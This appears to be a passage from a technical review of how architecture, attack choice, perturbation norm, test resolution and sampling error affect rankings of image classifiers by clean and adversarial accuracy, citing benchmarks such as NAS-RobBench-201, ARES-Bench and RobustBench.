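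Choosing an architecture by its accuracy under FGSM lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 7.1 points, a much larger trade-off than after adversarial training. The chosen network is nearly the best under FGSM but 31 points below the best under APGD.

Architecture also has a large effect on the robustness of undefended networks of equal size. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from about 21% to 40%. The more robust architectures may not keep their advantage after adversarial training.

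Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved convolutional networks for robustness while giving every candidate only ordinary training. They scored candidates on clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, because a stronger attack would reduce every candidate's accuracy to near zero and make the candidates too similar to rank. They then compared the winner with NSGA-Net, the earlier design that the search started from, training each network ten times on CIFAR-10.

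| Network | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: FGSM | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 95.6% | 38.0% | 84.9% | 40.0% |
| NERO-Net | 93.5% | 44.8% | 84.1% | 34.0% |

After ordinary training, NERO-Net is almost seven points ahead under FGSM, although PGD-20 reduces both networks to about zero. After adversarial training, it is six points behind under AutoAttack. (The 40% in the paper's abstract is NERO-Net's survival share, not its robust accuracy.)

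Network size and the training recipe may explain part of this reversal. NERO-Net has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million, and Valentim and colleagues suggest that the shared recipe suited the smaller network better. NERO-Net was more robust to l2 attacks after adversarial training, but the search did not find a network that was more robust under the threat model it targeted.

### Sweeps of WideResNet depth and width

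Two groups have tried every combination of a few depths or widths in WideResNets, which are much larger than the networks in NAS-RobBench-201. A WideResNet has three stages, each a series of residual blocks, and the image representation shrinks from one stage to the next.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues gave each of the three stages of a WRN-34-10 one of five depths and trained all 125 resulting networks adversarially on CIFAR-10. The standard design, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th for robust accuracy under PGD-20. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best of them had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many parameters as the standard design.

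Narrowing the last stage worked about as well. Cutting its width from 10 to 4 gave the network 87.0% clean and 55.0% robust accuracy, with only 17 million parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues then applied the same change to three other convolutional networks and to a larger WideResNet, which they also widened elsewhere to keep its parameter count about the same. The table shows how many points each accuracy changed, at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy and at the end of training.

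| Network | Best checkpoint: clean | Best checkpoint: robust | Final: clean | Final: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | −0.50 | +0.51 | +0.39 | +1.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.06 | +0.37 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| DARTS network | −0.76 | +0.78 | +0.44 | +2.92 |
| WRN-34-12 | +0.65 | +2.26 | +0.91 | +1.16 |

At the best checkpoint, the ranking flips between clean accuracy and robustness in three of the four comparisons, though the differences are small. At the end of training it flips in none of them, because the redesigned networks are better on both metrics. The paper's AutoAttack figures show the same pattern, but the redesigned DARTS network and the redesigned DenseNet have identical figures at both checkpoints. This is probably a copying error, so PGD-20 is safer to use here.

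The WideResNet result also depends on how size is measured. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the redesigned network has about as many parameters as the WRN-34-12 (68 million vs. 66 million) but needs twice as much computation per image. Some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

Huang, Lu and colleagues ran a larger sweep, with 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width. Total depth and total width predicted robust accuracy poorly, but how they were distributed across stages mattered. The best networks again had a small last stage, with about half as many blocks as each of the other two. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones.

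The preference for narrow networks may partly result from the training method. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained by default with TRADES at a robustness weight of 6, which Wu and colleagues had found too low for wide networks. The preference for a small last stage is better supported, because it also appeared in the 2021 sweep, which used ordinary adversarial training and so had no robustness weight.

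The 2022 sweep reports only robust accuracy, so it cannot show whether the same depths and widths are best on clean images. Huang, Lu and colleagues report both clean and robust accuracy for RobustResNet-A1, a network that combines their scaling rule with an improved residual block. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet and three networks found by earlier robust searches, all with similar computation per image.

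| Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 84.95% | 52.90% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 84.57% | 47.48% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 83.91% | 51.37% |

The top three networks rank in the same order on clean and robust accuracy. Only RobNet and RACL switch order, with RobNet 0.7 points higher on clean accuracy but 3.9 points lower on robust accuracy. A reversal between well-designed networks can therefore be much larger than those in NAS-RobBench-201.

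A later paper on design principles by Peng and colleagues, who also developed RobArch, suggests that good redesigns usually improve both clean and robust accuracy. They redesigned several ResNets and WideResNets, again with a small last stage, and trained them with various methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 27 comparisons, and clean accuracy rose in 25.

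The two groups disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, a component that reweights a network's feature channels. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that adding it in the standard way reduced robustness. Peng and colleagues found that its effect depends on how strongly it compresses channel information. In a WRN-22-10, mild compression raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 87.0% and robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.1%, while strong compression lowered them to 82.9% and 47.4%. They tried six levels of compression, and the six resulting networks and the original rank in the same order on clean accuracy as on robust accuracy.

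### Predicting robustness without training

Because exhaustive training is so expensive, some researchers try to predict robust accuracy from an untrained network. Wu, Liu and colleagues provide some theory for this, based on the neural tangent kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\lim_{m\to\infty}\Big\langle\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial W},\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial W}\Big\rangle$$

Here f is the network's output, W its initial parameters and m its width. The kernel measures how much a training step on one image would change the output for another. Its values for all pairs of N training images form a matrix K. For purely adversarial training, and leaving out logarithmic factors and a small extra term, the theory gives these upper bounds:

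$$\text{clean error}\lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top}K_{\rho}^{-1}y}{N}},\qquad \text{robust error}\lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top}K_{2\rho}^{-1}y}{N}}$$

L is the number of layers and y is the list of labels. K_ρ is computed on attacked images, and K_2ρ on images attacked twice in a row. An architecture affects the two bounds through different matrices, so the design with the better bound on clean error can have the worse bound on robust error. The theory therefore allows designs to rank differently on clean and robust error, but it does not predict that they will, since the bounds may be far above the actual errors. It also assumes very wide networks whose parameters barely change during training.

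In the benchmark, kernels computed on attacked images predicted accuracy after adversarial training better than the kernel computed on clean images did. KNAS, a search that scores untrained networks with such a kernel, found networks with 76.7% clean and 47.2% robust accuracy. Random search did about as well but needed the results of 150 adversarially trained networks.

Searches designed for robustness do not always do better. AdvRush looks for networks whose loss changes smoothly around each image, but in this space it found one with only 58.7% clean and 33.0% robust accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues tested an AdvRush network from a different search space, and it beat a WideResNet on both metrics. A search method's success in one design space is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in another.

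Recent searches also try to avoid training. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) estimates an upper bound on the adversarial loss from a network's initial weights alone. In *TRNAS*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched a space of about 10²⁰ networks in 0.02 GPU days, or roughly half an hour, and report more robust networks than earlier searches found. They adversarially trained only the network they selected. No one can train all 10²⁰ networks to check how close that one came to the best. NAS-RobBench-201 allows this check for a small space, and *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, describes the benchmark as a common framework for future work.

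Other researchers include attacks in the search itself. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes evolutionary searches of this kind, including MORAS, which looks for the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to several attacks.

### Limits of a complete table

Researchers who train every network in a design space don't have to choose which ones to compare, but they still choose the space and the training recipe. NAS-RobBench-201 contains only small convolutional networks and images of at most 32×32 pixels. Wu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no transformers. Its high correlation may therefore not hold when comparing a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ViT on ImageNet.

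The benchmark trains every cell with a weight decay of 0.0001, the value that Pang and colleagues found poor for robust accuracy but harmless for clean accuracy. If some cells are more sensitive to this setting than others, a better value would change their order on robust accuracy and might lower the correlation.

Training more varied architectures with a single recipe could make the whole ranking misleading. Peng and colleagues tested many ImageNet networks with fast adversarial training. A ResNet-50 reached 56.1% clean and 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with 38.8% and 18.5% for Swin-T and 21.4% and 10.5% for ConvNeXt-T. They attribute the poor results of the two newer designs to differences in optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. ConvNeXt-T did far better in experiments by Singh and colleagues, who used a recipe that suited it.

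## Re-testing trained models: perturbation size, norm, attack and sampling error

The ranking of two trained networks can change when researchers change the size or norm of the perturbation, the attack, the resolution of the test images, or the images themselves.

### Robustness curves

In 2021, Tang and colleagues found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the conflict to the studies' different perturbation sizes. They did not repeat the studies at equal sizes, so other differences may also have contributed, but size alone can produce such a conflict. For instance, Bai and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained DeiT-S was more robust than their ResNet-50 at a perturbation limit of 0.001, but both had zero robust accuracy at 4/255.

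ARES-Bench gives each network a robustness curve instead of a single figure. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest perturbation size at which the attack succeeds. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images for which this size is larger than ε. At ε = 0, this is the clean accuracy. For example, in tests by Singh and colleagues, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem had an accuracy of 75.9% on clean images, 66.9% at ε = 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

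If two networks swap rank between clean and robust accuracy, their curves of accuracy against perturbation size cross. When one network leads on clean images and the other leads at 4/255, the crossing lies between 0 and 4/255, and a test at a size below the crossing would show no swap.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that curves of accuracy against perturbation size crossed mainly among ordinarily trained networks. Some of the most accurate networks, such as Swin-B, lost accuracy quickly as the perturbation grew, while ViT kept the most accuracy under large perturbations. Networks trained against perturbations of the same size had roughly parallel curves, so the test size seldom changed their ranking.

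The exception in ARES-Bench is a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, which another group had trained against larger perturbations. Under AutoAttack, it has lower robust accuracy than the benchmark's own ResNet-152 at 4/255 (41.0% compared with 46.7%) but higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

Results from Singh and colleagues show a similar crossing within one architecture. A ConvNeXt-B they had trained for 250 epochs against perturbations of 4/255 has 75.9% clean accuracy and 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. A version they fine-tuned for 25 epochs against perturbations of 8/255 has 71.7% and 33.2%. A fair comparison of architectures therefore needs to match the perturbation size across models in both training and testing.

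### Norms that training did not cover

Most networks in these comparisons were trained only against l-infinity attacks. Singh and colleagues also re-tested many of them under l2 and l1 attacks, with perturbation limits of 2 and 75 respectively. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained by Bai and colleagues | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
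| ViT-S, trained by Bai and colleagues | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, trained by Debenedetti and colleagues | 71.6% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem, 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem, 250 epochs | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem, 250 epochs | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The two networks from Bai and colleagues are a point apart under l-infinity attacks, but the transformer leads by 23 points under l2 attacks and by 18 under l1 attacks. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the two designs are equally robust therefore holds only for the norm they trained against.

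The transformer's lead may not come from attention. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and his co-authors trained has no attention, like the ResNet-50, yet it matches or beats the ViT-S under both unseen norms. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-S were also trained with different optimisers and augmentation.

A small change to a convolutional network can improve its robustness much more under some attack norms than others. Singh and colleagues replaced the patch stem of ConvNeXt-T with two layers of 3×3 filters and trained both versions from random weights. Robust accuracy rose by half a percentage point under l-infinity attacks, but from 28.9% to 40.2% under l2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under l1 attacks.

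They also varied the size of the filters in the stem's first layer:

| First-layer filters | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

The order under l-infinity attacks is the reverse of the order under the other two norms. In these runs, the stem started from random weights and the rest of the network from ordinarily trained ones. When Singh and colleagues first gave the whole network ordinary training, the difference between 5×5 and 3×3 filters almost disappeared under every norm, so the effect depends on the initial weights as well as the design.

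The effect of augmentation also depends on the norm and the stem. For ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, heavy augmentation raised l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 4.3 and l1 accuracy by 4.0. With a convolutional stem, it raised all three by about five points. A recipe chosen for its l-infinity results can therefore make a network less robust to l2 and l1 attacks.

Among the base-size models, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.5 points under l-infinity attacks but trails it by 7.2 points under l2 attacks and 8.7 under l1 attacks.

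The effect of the norm can also depend on the perturbation size. The ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench leads XCiT-L12, a transformer that Debenedetti and his co-authors trained, by 8.2 points under l-infinity attacks at 4/255. Under l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, Liu, Dong and colleagues measured 71.4% for both. With an l2 limit of 2, Singh and colleagues measured 49.4% for XCiT-L12 and 44.7% for ConvNeXt-B. The two groups used different samples of images, but a gap of almost five points is too large for that to explain.

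These tests are useful to someone who cannot predict which kind of attack a network will face. They don't show which architecture would be more robust to l2 attacks after training against them, because none of the networks were trained that way.

### Test resolution

Singh and colleagues trained all their networks on images of 224×224 pixels, but the networks can also classify larger ones. Enlarging an image to 256×256 pixels gives the attacker 31% more colour values to change, each by as much as before, but it can also help the network recognise the object. At 4/255 the benefit to the network was larger, and every network they tested was most robust at 256×256 or 288×288 pixels.

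The larger images removed a ranking flip between the two base-size networks with convolutional stems:

| Test resolution | ConvNeXt-B: clean | ConvNeXt-B: robust | ViT-B: clean | ViT-B: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 76.6% | 55.8% |

At 256 pixels, ConvNeXt-B leads in both clean and robust accuracy, though the gaps in clean accuracy are small at both resolutions (0.4 and 0.3 points). The gap in robust accuracy between two smaller networks changed more, from 0.2 points at 224 pixels (44.2% for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a patch stem and 44.0% for ViT-S) to 2.2 points at their best resolutions (46.4% and 44.2%).

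The best resolution also depends on the perturbation size. For ConvNeXt-B, raising the resolution from 224 to 288 pixels increased robust accuracy by 1.1 points at 4/255 but lowered it by 0.6 points at 8/255.

Under the l2 norm, it is less clear how to test models equally at different image resolutions. If the limit stays at 2, the attacker can change each pixel less, on average, in a larger image. Singh and colleagues therefore increased the limit in proportion to the image's width, to about 2.3 at 256 pixels, and then found only marginal gains from higher resolution.

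### Attack strength

Since attacks can miss damaging perturbations, measured robust accuracy is the true value R plus an error u, the share of images on which the attack missed one. Network A appears more robust than network B when

$$R_A+u_A > R_B+u_B$$

If the attack misses adversarial examples equally often on both networks, it overstates both accuracies but keeps their order. The order reverses if the attack overstates the less robust network's accuracy by more than the other's, and the difference exceeds the true gap. A gradient-based attack may miss more often on a network whose gradients are small or change direction sharply within the permitted perturbation range.

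In ARES-Bench, the order of several pairs of networks depends on the attack. The three adversarially trained networks below provide two examples, with accuracies measured on 1,000 images at 4/255.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 70.7% | 51.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 70.5% | 51.8% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 67.0% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 41.0% |

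Under FGSM, ViT-S, the Wide-ResNet-50 and the denoising network are within half a point of one another. ViT-S leads the Wide-ResNet-50 under PGD-100, and AutoAttack widens the gap to 4.4 points. The denoising network is harder to judge, because it still leads ViT-S by 1.3 points under PGD-100. Compared with PGD-100, AutoAttack lowers the denoising network's accuracy by 7.8 points and that of ViT-S by only 3.8, which puts ViT-S ahead by 2.7. ResNet-101 and XCiT-S also trail the denoising network under PGD-100 but lead it under AutoAttack.

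One other apparent reversal is probably a misprint. XCiT-L's reported accuracy is 57.1% under PGD-100, just above ConvNeXt-S, but only 55.7% under FGSM, a much weaker attack that should leave accuracy higher, and 49.6% under AutoAttack.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, examine whether the results of a short attack can help predict those of a longer one. "Budget" here means the number of attack steps, and the perturbation size is fixed. They took 42 pre-trained networks, trained only a new output layer on 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. A ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct predictions after 10 steps but 8.4% after 200. For a ViT-S/16 pre-trained without labels, the share fell by only two points.

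Their method starts from the margin M, the score of the correct class minus that of the runner-up. Let L be the largest fall in the margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts, D₁ the actual fall after one step, and D_k the fall after k steps. They define three quantities:

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

The model's prediction stays the same if λ + κ − 1 − ρ_k is above zero. Only ρ_k, the drift, depends on the number of steps. Suppose the margin is 3, its predicted fall is 2, and its actual fall is 1.5 after one step and 2.4 after ten. Then λ is 1.5, κ is 0.25 and the drift after ten steps is 0.45, so the sum is 0.3 and the prediction stays the same. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, the drift rises to 0.85, the sum falls to −0.1 and the prediction changes.

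Across the 42 networks, the share of predictions that survived ten steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006), while median drift after ten steps had a correlation of 0.81. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points. If a researcher could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17, choosing those with the highest survival after ten steps would find five, and choosing at random would find between four and five on average.

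None of the 42 networks was adversarially trained. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tested four that were, whose accuracy did not fall between 10 and 200 attack steps. However, the l2 limit was 0.25, an eighth of the one Singh and colleagues used, so the test was easy for robust networks. At the usual l-infinity limit, longer attacks still reduce accuracy after adversarial training. The original ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues lost 6.4 points between PGD-5 and PGD-100.

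More recent evidence suggests that reversals are uncommon when both attacks are strong. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 robust ImageNet models by PGD-50 at 8/255 and by AutoAttack at 4/255. The two rankings disagree on only three of the 91 model pairs. The PGD ranking used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, so it compares the share of those images each model still classified correctly under attack, not robust accuracy.

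For a fixed threat model and set of images, each network has one true robust accuracy, which attacks only estimate. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that adversarial robustness has no ground truth independent of the test. Their two tests used different limits, so both rankings could be correct.

They also propose a score that needs no attack and measures how well the edges in an image line up with the edges in the network's gradient for that image. With one source of images, the score gave the same order as AutoAttack in 99% of the comparisons on the three disputed pairs, but a version tuned to match PGD-50 mostly gave the same order as PGD-50. The score therefore can't determine which order is right.

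### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, because a test set is only a sample of possible images. If a network's accuracy is p, the standard error on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.71 points, so the 95% margin is about 1.4 points either way. The margin is 3.1 points on 1,000 images and 0.4 points on 50,000.

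Comparisons between two networks are usually more precise than this suggests, because both face the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Only the images on which they differ affect the gap. If b is the share that only the first network gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the gap is b − c and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 5,000 images, only the first network is right on 10% and only the second is right on 9%. The first leads by one point, with a standard error of 0.62 points and a 95% margin of 1.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 7,300 images. If the percentages were 3% and 2% instead, the same lead would have a margin of 0.6 points and would be much more convincing. Readers can't tell from two accuracies in a table how often the networks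 differ, so papers need to report b and c or the margin itself.

Some conclusions are safe without this information. b and c add up to at most 100%, so the margin on 5,000 images is at most 2.8 points. ViT-B's leads over ConvNeXt-B, 7.2 points under l2 attacks and 8.7 under l1 attacks, are far larger than that margin.

Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied under AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images, with robust accuracies of 35.51% and 35.50%. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, Singh and colleagues measured 35.54% and 36.56%, a one-point lead for the transformer, which they call ViT-S. These are almost certainly the same trained networks. Singh and colleagues credit both to Bai and colleagues, the clean accuracies agree to within 0.12 points, and the ResNet's robust accuracy matches that of the GELU version, whereas the ReLU version had 26.41%. If the ResNet and the transformer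 differ on 19% of the images, as in the example above, chance alone could easily turn a tie into a gap of this size.

Most papers use the same 5,000 images, so a network that happens to suit those images will do well every time, and repeating the test in another paper does not average out this sampling error.

A change in which network leads from one attack to another can also be meaningless. On the full 50,000 images, the GELU ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S under PGD-5, trails it under PGD-10, PGD-50 and PGD-100, and leads again under AutoAttack. None of these gaps is larger than 0.06 points, while the margin of sampling error would be about 0.4 points if the networks differed on 19% of the images.

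The two ARES-Bench examples deserve more weight, though not in every detail. On 1,000 images, with the same rate of disagreement, the margin of error is 2.7 points. Under AutoAttack, ViT-S is clearly ahead of the Wide-ResNet-50, but its lead over the denoising network is only as large as the margin. There is stronger evidence that switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers the denoising network's accuracy more than ViT-S's. The denoising network classified 78 fewer images correctly after the switch, and ViT-S 38 fewer. If AutoAttack succeeds on every image that PGD-100 does, the margin on this 40-image difference is at most about 21 images.

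Comparing many networks can also produce apparent differences by chance. If 14 networks were equally robust, about five of their 91 pairs would still differ by more than the 95% margin for that pair.

### Variation between training seeds

These margins apply to particular trained networks. A claim about architectures must also allow for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Retraining the same architecture with another seed gives a different network with slightly different accuracy.

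The evidence on seeds comes mostly from WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in robust accuracy over five runs, while Wu and colleagues found spreads of up to 0.45 points over three. Huang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 by two methods with four seeds each. When they increased the attack from 10 to 200 steps, robust accuracy fell by 38.9 ± 1.9 points with one method and 35.2 ± 0.7 with the other, so the variation may depend on the training method. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so their results are a weak guide to full adversarial training.

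Singh and colleagues give a single ImageNet result for each network and recipe. Their experiments took about 20,000 GPU hours, so repeating every run with several seeds would have taken several times as many.

For two architectures with one training run each, the standard error of the gap combines both sources of variation:

$$\sqrt{s_{\text{images}}^2+s_A^2+s_B^2}$$

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between seeds. If each is 0.3 points and the images contribute 0.62, as in the example with 5,000 images, the 95% margin rises from 1.2 to 1.5 points, about the size of ConvNeXt-B's lead over ViT-B under l-infinity attacks. Testing on more images would reduce only the first term, so with a single run of each architecture, the seeds alone would still leave a margin of 0.8 points.
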